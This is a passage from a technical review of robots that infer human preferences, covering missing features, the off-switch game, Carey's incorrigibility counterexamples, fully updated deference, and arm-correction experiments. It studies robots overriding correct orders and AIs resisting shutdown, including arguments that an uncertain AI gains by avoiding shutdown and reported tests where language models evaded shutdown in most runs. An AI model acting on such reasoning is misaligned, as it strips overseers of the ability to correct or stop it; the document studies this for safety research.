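| 10 | 10 | 1.4 |

A robot that infers the person's values does as well as an obedient one when it has between five and six features. Hadfield-Menell writes that the robot "never recovers from missing features", which is true in the sense that it never reaches the maximum of 1.4, but a robot that lacks one feature in ten still does much better than an obedient one. This person makes fairly serious mistakes, and a robot that knows 90% of what they care about can correct most of them. If the person were more reliable, there would be fewer mistakes to correct, and the robot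 would need more features to match an obedient one. If the person were perfectly reliable, missing any feature that matters would make the robot do worse than an obedient one.

### The same three orders, with a laptop

The speed-or-spills example shows how this happens. The robot has the same two hypotheses as before and still assumes β = 1. Suppose the owner never makes a mistake and cares only about the laptop, for which the robot has no feature. In the first two jobs, the careful action keeps the cup away from the laptop. Somebody moves the laptop before the third job, so the fast action is now the safe one. The owner therefore orders the careful action twice and then the fast one.

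The robot receives the same orders as before, so it again puts the probability that the owner cares about spills at 0.731, treats the third order as a mistake and carries the cup carefully over the laptop. This override was right more often than not in the earlier example, but here the order was correct and the owner loses 1.

The robot does worse as it receives more orders. Suppose the careful action is the safe one in two thirds of all jobs. The robot becomes practically certain that the owner cares about spills, and it overrides every order to be fast. All of those orders are correct, so Δ settles at −1/3 per round. The robot has little reason to suspect its model, because it expects an owner with β = 1 to get 27% of orders wrong and counts 33% as wrong here.

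With the laptop as a third hypothesis, the robot gives each of the three a prior of 1/3. Under the laptop hypothesis, all three orders are correct, which has probability 0.731³, or 0.391. The other two likelihoods are 0.144 for spills and 0.053 for speed, as before. The probability that the owner cares about the laptop is 0.391/(0.391 + 0.144 + 0.053), or about 0.67. The fast action suits an owner who cares about the laptop or about speed, so its expected reward is 0.76, compared with 0.24 for the careful one, and the robot obeys.

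The extra hypothesis makes the robot do worse if the owner cares only about spills and the third order was a slip. The robot now obeys the slip, because it looks like a correct order from someone who is protecting a laptop. To tell the two owners apart, the robot needs jobs in which protecting the laptop and avoiding spills require different actions. If it had already seen two more jobs in which the fast action was safe for the laptop and the owner still ordered the careful one, it would put the probability that the owner cares only about spills at about 0.70 after the slip, and it would correct the slip. After only one such job, it would still obey. Milli and colleagues found this temporary loss with extra features.

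Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of giving the robot too many features. In the laptop example, if the feature is missing, the owner loses a third of the possible reward for as long as they own the robot, while an extra feature leaves a few slips uncorrected. The advice assumes that the designer can think of the laptop. A robot with more features also needs more teaching, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies robots that have all the candidate features but receive uneven evidence about the features' weights.

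### Features that are not random

The simulation isolates the effect of the feature set by making both the person and the features artificial. Apart from the features, the simulated person chooses by exactly the formula that the robot assumes. The results therefore don't cover cases where a feature is missing and the person's mistakes also follow some other pattern, such as forgetting about the laptop whenever the phone rings.

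All ten features also matter equally on average and vary in every round. In a home, a feature might matter in only one job out of a hundred, but matter more than everything else in that job. A robot that lacked it would seem to work well for months. A designer therefore can't use the table's break-even point, at half the features, to decide how many features a household robot can safely lack.

The simulation's most important assumption is that features are independent. Under that assumption, a robot that lacks some features still always learns the weights of its other features in the right ratios. If features are correlated, those weights can be wrong too. For example, if the laptop always sits in front of the owner, orders that protect it also keep the cup away from the owner, so a robot without a laptop feature learns a large weight for distance from the owner. That weight protects the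 laptop only until the laptop moves.

Correlation also makes extra features dangerous. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict which of two robot motions a simulated person would prefer, and then trained robots to maximise the predicted reward. In one task, a simulated arm had to bring its tip to a target. After training on more than 52,000 comparisons, the network predicted 96.6% of new comparisons correctly. But the arm trained on its predictions folded itself up and spun, and it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward.

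The network's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which were not directly part of the true reward but were correlated with it in the training data. When Tien and colleagues removed these inputs, the arm performed much better. Its performance fell almost linearly with the number of these inputs they left in.

In another task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. Nearly all the training motions approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's, instead of a small distance between them. The robot could therefore score higher by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

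These failures require irrelevant features that are correlated with the relevant ones, and a robot that reaches situations unlike those it learned from once it starts to optimise. The simulations by Milli and colleagues had neither, because they drew new independent features in every round, so the robot always acted on the same kind of situation it had learned from. Tien and colleagues also used simulated preferences, and a network is more flexible than a weighted sum, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a robot arm with twenty hand-picked features. Still, the effect is a good reason not to add every available measurement to the feature list. Milli and colleagues published a notebook that reruns all their experiments, and replacing its independent features with correlated ones would be a useful test.

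### Obeying first and checking the model

If a robot could tell that it lacked features, it could simply obey. Milli and colleagues propose a test for this, based on Theorem 4. If a maximum likelihood robot would refuse the first order it receives, no weights on its features make that order best, and it may be missing features.

The robot carries out every order during an initial burn-in period. For each order, it also works out what it would have done if that order had been the only one. At the end of the period, it calculates the share of orders it would have followed. If the share is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, the robot stays obedient for good. If the share is above that, it switches to inference, using all the orders so far.

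Milli and colleagues write that this share should be close to one "if undominated orders are expected to be rare". They must mean "dominated", because the robot follows undominated orders.

In simulations with a burn-in of ten orders, the robot with the check achieved a higher Δ than the plain maximum likelihood robot when features were missing, and did as well when none were. The check depends on the robot using maximum likelihood, since a posterior-mean robot may refuse its first order merely because of its prior.

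The geometry limits what the check can detect. A robot with nine of the ten features can follow every first order, so it always passes. That is the right outcome in this simulation, because such a robot gains 1.1 per round from inference. The check is less reliable for robots with four or five features. With ten burn-in orders and ε below 0.1, a robot fails if it refuses a single order. If people ordered actions without regard to whether they were dominated, a robot with three features would pass about 14% of the time, one with four about 60%, and one with five more than 90%. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since people tend to order actions that stand out. The check therefore usually passes a robot with four features, which then loses about 0.5 per round.

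The test would not help the laptop's owner. With only two actions available, a robot can always find weights that favour either one. It would follow each of the first orders, pass the test with a perfect score and then start overruling correct orders.

Having more actions to choose from makes the check more sensitive, but perhaps not by much when the robot has many features. Grivas and colleagues note that translation models often choose among about 30,000 word pieces using about 1,000 features, far too few to guarantee that every piece can be ranked first. Yet they found pieces that could never be ranked first in only 13 of the 150 language and translation models they examined. Those models learned their features from data, so they are only loosely comparable to a robot.

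The check can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the person cares about only one feature, and the robot's feature set includes it. An unreliable person will sometimes order one of the eight dominated actions by mistake. The robot will conclude that its feature set is incomplete and obey from then on, even though it should correct such mistakes. The check therefore suits robots that would rarely receive a dominated order if their feature set were right.

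Burn-in is a special case of what Milli and colleagues call policy mixing. In round n, the robot obeys with probability cₙ and otherwise acts on its inference, and cₙ shrinks to zero over time. This makes the robot more obedient early on, when its estimates are worst, and it still reaches the maximum advantage if the model is right. Without a check, mixing only postpones the damage from a wrong model. If inference loses 0.5 per round, a robot that obeys 80% of the time loses 0.1, and the loss rises toward 0.5 as cₙ falls. Ryan Carey later objected to relying on policy mixing as a safeguard.

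### Optimizing an objective that leaves something out

In the simulation, the features are independent, so a robot that ignores one gets an average value of it. Often, though, a machine can do better on what it measures by giving up something it doesn't measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved that the loss can then be arbitrarily large.

In this model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the person's utility U is continuous and rises with each of them. A constraint function C also rises with each attribute and can't exceed zero, so once C reaches zero, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the robot an objective that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those, and the robot maximizes this objective subject to the constraint.

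If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that is included. This may be harmless if the minimum is high enough.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not harmless:

- For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this loosely as saying that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
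- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Then, for any u, full optimisation leaves the person with a utility of u or less if the floor is low enough. A lower floor therefore allows a greater loss. The compactness condition is also necessary for this result to hold for every incomplete objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that ensure compactness and are easier to check. U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Raising any attribute must always use up at least some minimum amount of the constraint. The utility the person gains per unit of constraint must never increase as the attribute grows, and must eventually shrink to zero.

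A small example meets all of these conditions. Let s₁ be a robot's speed and s₂ the laptop's safety, with the constraint s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0 and the utility

U = −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂)

Speed (s₁) and safety (s₂) both start at 0, where U is −2. A robot told to maximise only speed trades away all the safety it can. If safety has a floor of −5, the robot ends at s₁ = 5 and s₂ = −5, and U is about −148. If the floor is −10, U is about −22,000. By then, extra speed adds almost nothing to U, while each further loss of safety lowers U by more than the last.

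Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and maximises only revenue and engagement. Moving to 5, 5, 5 and 5 raises the total to 20, but the system continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1, lower than at the start. The loss stops there because pushing an attribute below zero increases its square again, which frees no more resources. The example therefore shows utility rising and then falling, but not falling without limit.

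Hadfield-Menell presents this theorem as the general explanation of why missing features do more harm than extra ones. He draws on an argument about pay by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom. A school that rewards teachers for test scores may get less creative teaching, because creativity is hard to measure and competes for the same hours. Extra features make all the relevant weights harder to learn, whereas a missing feature hides one source of value from the robot without making the others harder to learn.

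The theorem makes stronger assumptions than the simulation, namely that attributes compete for shared resources and that the robot's changes accumulate. In the simulation, attributes don't compete and every round starts afresh, which is why a robot can lack four features out of ten and still outperform an obedient robot. A robot arm carrying coffee falls somewhere between the two. The shortest path often passes over whatever is in the middle of the desk, so saving time tends to put the laptop at risk.

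Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged. If it can do that, and its objective scores the listed attributes as the person would, any gain in the objective makes the person better off. This is difficult because the robot must avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their work among proposals to limit how strongly a system optimises a faulty objective.

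The second remedy is for the person to update the objective regularly. This is not enough by itself, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next update. In that worst case, the best the person can do is switch the robot off at once. But small steps are guaranteed to help if the robot wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from one attribute goes into another, and if the objective lists the attributes that currently give the person the most utility per unit of constraint. The person can then change the list before the robot goes too far. If the robot also leaves the omitted attributes alone, and the person always lists the attributes with the highest and lowest utility per unit of constraint, the process converges to the best possible state.

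An obedient robot receives something like this update in every round. The owner sees where the laptop is and orders a path that avoids it, which the robot can follow without a laptop feature. An inferring robot without that feature may treat the same order as a mistake, and then the owner's correction has no effect.

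## Counterexamples: when a faulty model makes the robot ignore correction

If a robot keeps treating its owner's orders as mistakes, the owner can still switch it off, provided the robot allows it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a robot has a reason to allow this if it is unsure what its owner wants and the owner is reliable enough. Later authors examined how much of that result still holds when the robot's model of its owner or of the world is wrong.

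### The off-switch game

In this game, a robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person. It can act without waiting for the person, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

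*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, a software assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves in the 60% of cases where she wants the hotel, which is then worth 30 on average, and refuses in the rest. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

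If the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the action's value, U, might be either positive or negative. Deferring helps because the person's choice depends on U. If the switch were pressed at random, waiting would give the robot only a fraction of the action's average value, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

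A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something if there is any chance that the person will decide wrongly, so it defers only to a perfectly rational person. Refusing to defer can be the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

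Most cases lie between these two. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to defer is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and a correction is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. The other term is what the robot gains because the person is more likely to stop a worse action. If μ is 1 and the person is noisily rational with β = 1, the robot gains 0.60 by deferring when σ is 3 but loses 0.13 when σ is 1, so in the second case it acts without asking.

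Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis beyond normal distributions and the noisily rational model, showing that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

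### Hearing an answer and ignoring it

A robot that waits in the off-switch game lets the person decide, whereas the robot in Milli and colleagues' supervision model hears the person's order and then decides for itself. Neth shows that this difference matters when the person's answers can mislead the robot.

Suppose Rob is more confident and puts the hotel's value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are always right. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, because of a bad line or because Alice isn't honest with herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob therefore books without asking if more than about 1.2% of answers are wrong. With the original range of −40 to 60, the limit would be 31%, so Rob tolerates far more wrong answers when he is less confident.

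Suppose that 2% of answers mislead, and that Rob asks anyway and hears "no". Rob is then 84% sure that Alice doesn't want the hotel. But she would lose at most 10 and might gain as much as 90, so booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. If Rob is free to decide after listening, it books the hotel despite her answer.

Neth accepts that this is sensible if Rob's prior is sensible. But uncertainty about preferences was meant to spare designers from having to specify those preferences correctly, and a correct prior over preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. Neth also argues that a machine can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it if it gives extra weight to worst cases or doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly. Such machines are possible designs rather than known ones. Misleading answers seem the more pressing problem for a household robot, since unreliable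 orders are the reason for building a robot that infers preferences at all.

### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) places the error in the robot's reward function. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. Carey dropped the supervision model's assumption that the robot knows the form of the person's reward. The robot may have the wrong formula, and it does not consider that possibility.

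In Carey's first game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The robot chooses between a risky action, worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one, worth 1. With probability 10%, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot computes it | 2 | 54 |
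| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

A robot with the right formula learns θ from the order and chooses well. The faulty robot prefers the risky action under both values of θ, so no order can change what it does. In 10% × 50% = 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ = 1, and the reward is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the remaining 95% of cases add at most 1.9, and the total is negative whatever the person orders.

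If the person always orders the better action, the inferring robot earns −1.05 on average, while an obedient robot would earn 1.5. The proof that an inferring robot never does worse than an obedient one on average does not apply here, because it requires the robot's beliefs about θ and the reward to be correct.

The size of the loss depends on Carey's numbers. If the probability of a sign error is q, the average is 1.5 − 25.5q, which is positive when q is below about 6%. The comparison also favors obedience, because the robot assumes the person makes a mistake less than 1% of the time, which leaves almost nothing for inference to correct. The game therefore proves that a faulty model can make a robot impossible to correct, but doesn't indicate how often this would happen.

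### Adding a shutdown order

Carey then gave the person a way to intervene. After the robot chooses the risky action, it enters a "button state", in which the person can order it to shut down, for a reward of 0. A faulty robot that treats the order as evidence still continues, because by its own formula continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0. The result is still −2.5.

The robot does better if it is hard-coded to always shut down when told to and uses inference for everything else. The person can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. If the person instead orders the risky action when θ is 0, the average rises to 1.45, close to what an obedient robot would earn.

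The protection fails if the robot can reach the same outcome without passing through the button state. A faulty robot rates the risky action as excellent and accounts for the fact that people sometimes give random orders. It therefore treats the button state as a small risk of being stopped by mistake and takes the other route, so the expected loss is again 2.5.

Carey considered two ways to change the robot's incentives:

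- **Pay the robot a large reward for shutting down.** A robot with the right formula then shuts down too, so the person gets nothing from either.
- **Pay it exactly what it expects to earn by continuing.** This idea, called utility indifference, removes the reason to avoid the button state, but only just. If the other route costs slightly more, the robot stays where the person can stop it. If the other route earns slightly more, perhaps because the robot can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button and the loss returns.

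A more careful version of utility indifference would leave the robot indifferent everywhere, so its choice would be undefined. Designers could break such ties in the person's favour, but Carey points out that the robot would then defer whenever shutdown was possible, and there would be little reason to give it any autonomy.

### A robot that passes its own test

Milli and colleagues had proposed a safeguard against faulty models, in which the robot obeys for an initial period and starts to infer the person's values only if it would also have followed those early orders when using its model. This check could catch the sign error. When a person with θ = 1 orders the safe action, the faulty robot finds no value of θ that makes that order best, so it stays obedient.

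Carey's counterexample to the check uses a different error. In every round the person chooses between a better action and a worse one, but the robot's software represents both as a single action. During the initial period the robot obeys. Its records show the same order every time, and its model predicted every order, so it passes the check with a perfect score. From then on, whenever it decides to take that action, it performs the worse version, so if the better version was shutting down, the robot never shuts down again.

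In the coffee example, the arm's software would have one entry, "carry the cup across", for both the path over the laptop and the path around it. A robot that groups similar movements together could plausibly make this error. The owner would probably notice the difference long before the robot did, but by then the robot would be treating complaints as noise.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little of the rest of the system as possible. He recommends a small module that detects shutdown commands, can override everything else, and is simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The robot should also have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible, but his failed patches show that designing these incentives is the hard part.

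### Fully updated deference

Carey's robots fail because of a mistake in their code. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects more generally that a robot has reason to defer only while it still has something to learn from people.

The argument starts with an AI that considers three possible utility functions equally likely. It is acting on one of them when it sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that this function is wrong, which leaves the other two. Suppose fully optimising the right function would score 10, people left to themselves would score 6, and a compromise between the two remaining functions would score 4 under either. Shutting down scores higher than the compromise, so the AI lets the programmers switch it off.

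But the AI can instead avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which function is right, and then optimise that one for a score of 10. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Arbital argues that designers can't keep an AI deferring to people by making it believe that it can never learn the right function. The AI defers only if it thinks that people act on that function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them. If it thinks that their behaviour has nothing to do with the function, it has no reason to defer.

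The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It isn't sure of the colour, and people try to use that doubt to persuade it to shut down. It asks them their favourite colour, they say red, and it goes ahead and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about the colour but certain that it should make paperclips, so learning the colour didn't correct its mistaken goal.

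The supervision model contains a milder version of this. A robot with the right model eventually ignores every mistaken order, and Milli and colleagues count that as success.

Defenders of preference uncertainty answer the objection in the same way. If the person's true preferences are among the robot's hypotheses and it learns correctly, then a fully informed robot that refuses to shut down is right to refuse, for the same reason that the car shouldn't obey the toddler. If they are not among the hypotheses, the problem is a faulty model, which can defeat other approaches to safety too. Some defenders add that the robot may take a very long time to finish learning, since a robot with a long future and a great deal at stake would have good reason to spend years making sure it understood the person's preferences.

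This reply is correct about the case where the model is right, but people want an off switch mainly for the case where the model is wrong. A long learning period doesn't solve the problem either, since a robot can refuse to be switched off while it learns. And if designers had a prior that reliably led to the right preferences, they could let a harmless program do the learning and inspect the result before giving it to a powerful machine. The objection therefore shows that uncertainty can't replace a good model of what people value. Uncertainty may still be useful while the robot is learning, and a coffee arm has a lot to learn about its owner for most of its working life.

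### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information and finds that the best possible robot sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, an assistant has a piece of code that deletes files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

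| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. The best they can do is refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The person answers as before, but the average rises to 7/4 because legacy code now runs on version 1.0, which is worth 3 and which the person would have refused.

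The assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can first report everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues show that when the person still knows less than the assistant, giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less, and so can letting the assistant send a short message first.

Nothing is wrong with this assistant's model, and the person is better off for not being asked. But an observer may find it hard to tell the assistant apart from one of Carey's faulty robots, since both skip the question because they expect to do better without it.

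### Robots that keep only a best guess

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe an off-switch game in which the person sends the robot a set of choices between pairs of options, and the robot uses a learning algorithm to estimate the person's utility from them. The person sometimes chooses wrongly between options of similar value, and a robot dealing with such a person defers only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty.

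In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that used only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Three robots that used different approximations of the full distribution over utility functions deferred in some cases and made broadly similar decisions.

This affects the maximum likelihood robot that Milli and colleagues favour for its early obedience. That robot follows a first order because the order is part of its evidence. In the off-switch game, it must decide whether to wait before it hears anything, and a robot with a single best guess expects no benefit from waiting for a fallible person. A robot using the same estimate can therefore obey a first order but be unwilling to ask in the off-switch game. The penalty for asking must also be small. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if messages carry any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will not defer even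 to a perfectly rational person.

A person can also look unreliable without making any mistakes. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider someone who has to choose between options they cannot compare. The coffee arm's owner might be unable to say whether a risk to the laptop is worse than a risk to a guest. If the owner has to pick anyway, they may order one path today and the other tomorrow. The robot treats such reversals as errors, lowers its estimate of the owner's reliability, and has less reason to defer. The remedy is to let people answer that they can't choose.

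Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking obedience to a shutdown order strictly above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. This would stop a robot from ignoring the order when the reward is large enough, as Carey's faulty robot does in the button state. It would not help a robot that fails to distinguish shutting down from some other action.

Experiments with language models give some idea of how well it works to tell a system that allowing shutdown takes priority. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses tests in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in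 2% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour, and that neither these tests nor the existing theorems establish that dangerous systems would be hard to shut down. The tests also involved no serious harm, so they provide little evidence about cases like Carey's, where obeying seems very harmful to the robot.

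### Errors about what the person was choosing between

A robot can infer preferences from an order only by comparing it with the other orders the person could have given. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about what those alternatives were. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

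The same error can make the coffee arm ignore a correction. Suppose the owner's weights are (2, 1) for distance from the laptop and distance from people, and β = 0.5. The robot starts with equal probabilities for (2, 1) and (0.5, 1). The owner doesn't realise that the arm can go around the laptop, and thinks the only alternative to the straight path is a worse one that passes 10 centimetres from both the laptop and the owner. The owner orders the straight path twice.

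The robot assumes that the owner considered the detour and rejected it. After two orders, it gives the true weights only a 4% probability. A robot that knew which paths the owner had in mind would give them 39%. Then the owner notices the detour and orders it. The first robot raises its probability to just 8%, so it overrules the order and takes the cup over the laptop, for a loss of 4. The better-informed robot takes the detour.

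Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch in four simulated grid worlds, where a robot had to reach a goal and some squares contained lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path they had thought of, and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and delay. Regret is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of alternatives.

| What the robot assumed about the person's alternatives | Had the person thought of the best path? | Mean regret |
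|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some wrongly included | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some wrongly included | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the robot's behaviour usually didn't suffer. The large mean in the last row comes from a few runs with very high regret, the worst of which reached 24.7. In these runs, the person's path was the best one they had thought of but the worst one on the robot's list. The robot therefore inferred that the person wanted as much lava and delay as possible, when they actually wanted as little as possible.

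The averages in the first two rows are near zero because the two directions of error cancel out when they are equally likely. If the person would have chosen the same path from either set, swapping the two sets exactly reverses the gain or loss.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that a person considered too many alternatives rather than too few, because the disasters occurred only when the robot's list left out some that the person had really considered. However, their experiments drew most of the sets of alternatives at random, and human oversights are not random. When they simulated a person who considered only paths that ended at the goal, that bias alone caused a regret of 0.666. The examples of the shopper and the coffee arm's owner show the same weakness in the advice, because both robots go wrong by assuming that the person considered an alternative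 they never noticed.

### Which of these errors would more features cure?

Adding a feature helps when the robot cannot represent something the person cares about. An AI that could represent a dislike of paperclips might learn it from people's alarm. Most of the robots above already had every feature they needed and failed for other reasons. Carey's faulty robot, for instance, has the right quantity in its formula but considers only the values 0 and 1 for θ. If it also considered −1, its formula would give the risky action its true value of −50, and an order to take the safe action would lead it to choose correctly.

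| Error | Would another feature cure it? | What would help | Would the initial obedience check notice it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot represent something the person cares about | Yes | Adding the feature | Sometimes |
| A sign is wrong in the reward formula | No | Allowing weights of either sign | Yes, once the person orders the safe action |
| The software treats two actions as one | No | Listing actions more finely | No |
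| The robot is wrong about which options the person considered | No | Asking, or modelling what people notice | Not in the coffee example |
| The robot takes forced choices between incomparable options for mistakes | No | Letting people decline to choose | No, if each order is best under some weights |

The check misses errors that leave each order looking reasonable by itself. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can always recognise when a person makes a choice that should be impossible under its model. They recommend that it then fall back on a safe default behaviour. For less obvious errors, they suggest that the robot look for unlikely combinations of options and choices and ask the person what they were choosing between.

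## Experiments in which people physically correct a robot arm

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) tested the missing-feature problem that Milli and colleagues had raised. Unlike the simulations and counterexamples so far, it used real people, who pushed a real robot arm while it worked. A push is a kind of order, but a vague one, because it changes the arm's path without showing what was wrong with it.

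In the paper's opening example, a robot arm carries a cup too close to a woman, so she pushes the arm away. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. Her push also lowers the arm a little, so the robot infers that she wants the cup lower and carries it closer to the table for the rest of the job. The arm is still too close to her, and the cup is now at the wrong height.

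Many robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. They give way while the person pushes and then return to the planned path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes an arm that learns from the push instead. It works out how the push would change the rest of its path and compares the features of the old and new paths. It then raises the reward weight of each feature that increased and lowers the weight of each feature that decreased. Participants rated this arm 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for an arm that only gave way, and they spent less time and used less force correcting it.

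Such an arm can learn things nobody meant to teach it even when it has all the right features. Someone pressing a cup down towards the table may tilt it by accident. In a second study, with 12 people, Losey and colleagues compared an arm that updated every weight after a push with one that updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. The arm that updated only one weight made fewer updates in the wrong direction. It also learned more accurate weights when both the height and the angle of the cup needed correcting, but it learned the height less accurately when only the height did. Updating one weight at a time would not help the woman in the example, because height is her robot's only feature.

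### Why keeping track of uncertainty does not help

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that she wants the cup lower and that she wants it higher, and gives each a probability of 1/2. She then pushes the arm mostly sideways. Suppose a person who wanted the cup lower would push like this once in 1,000 times, and a person who wanted it higher once in 100,000 times. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these numbers, so the robot becomes 99% sure that she wants the cup lower, even though the push was very unlikely under both hypotheses.

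Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, found this effect in a simulated arm that helps a person steer it towards a goal. They moved the arm along the best path to a goal that was not on the robot's list. The probability the robot assigned to one of the listed goals quickly rose to nearly 1. A robot that helped in proportion to this probability would have taken all control from the person and gone to the wrong place.

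The robot can avoid this mistake by treating β as unknown too. When β is low, all pushes are about equally likely whatever the person wants, so a push is almost no evidence about the weights. A low β is also the best explanation for a push that fits none of the possible weights, so such a push barely changes the robot's beliefs about them. In the proofs, β measured how reliable the person was, but here a low β is a sign that the robot has failed to understand the push.

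### Measuring the wasted effort in a push

Estimating β and the weights together takes too long for an arm that must respond while someone is pushing it, so Bobu and colleagues first estimate β from how efficient the push was.

Let u be the push, as a list of forces on the arm's joints, and let ‖u‖² be the effort it took. The robot calculates the features of the path that the push would produce. It then searches for u*, the push that would have produced the same feature values with the least effort. If the person meant to change those features, u should be close to u*.

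The model is noisily rational, with effort as the cost. Among the pushes that lead to the same features, the person picks one with probability proportional to exp(−β‖u‖²). After a standard approximation, the probability of the actual push is

P(u) ≈ C × β^(k/2) × exp(−βD), where D = ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²

Here D is the wasted effort, k is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for this arm, which has seven joints), and C does not depend on β. The logarithm is (k/2) ln β − βD plus a constant. Its slope, k/(2β) − D, is zero at the best estimate:

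β̂ = k / (2D)

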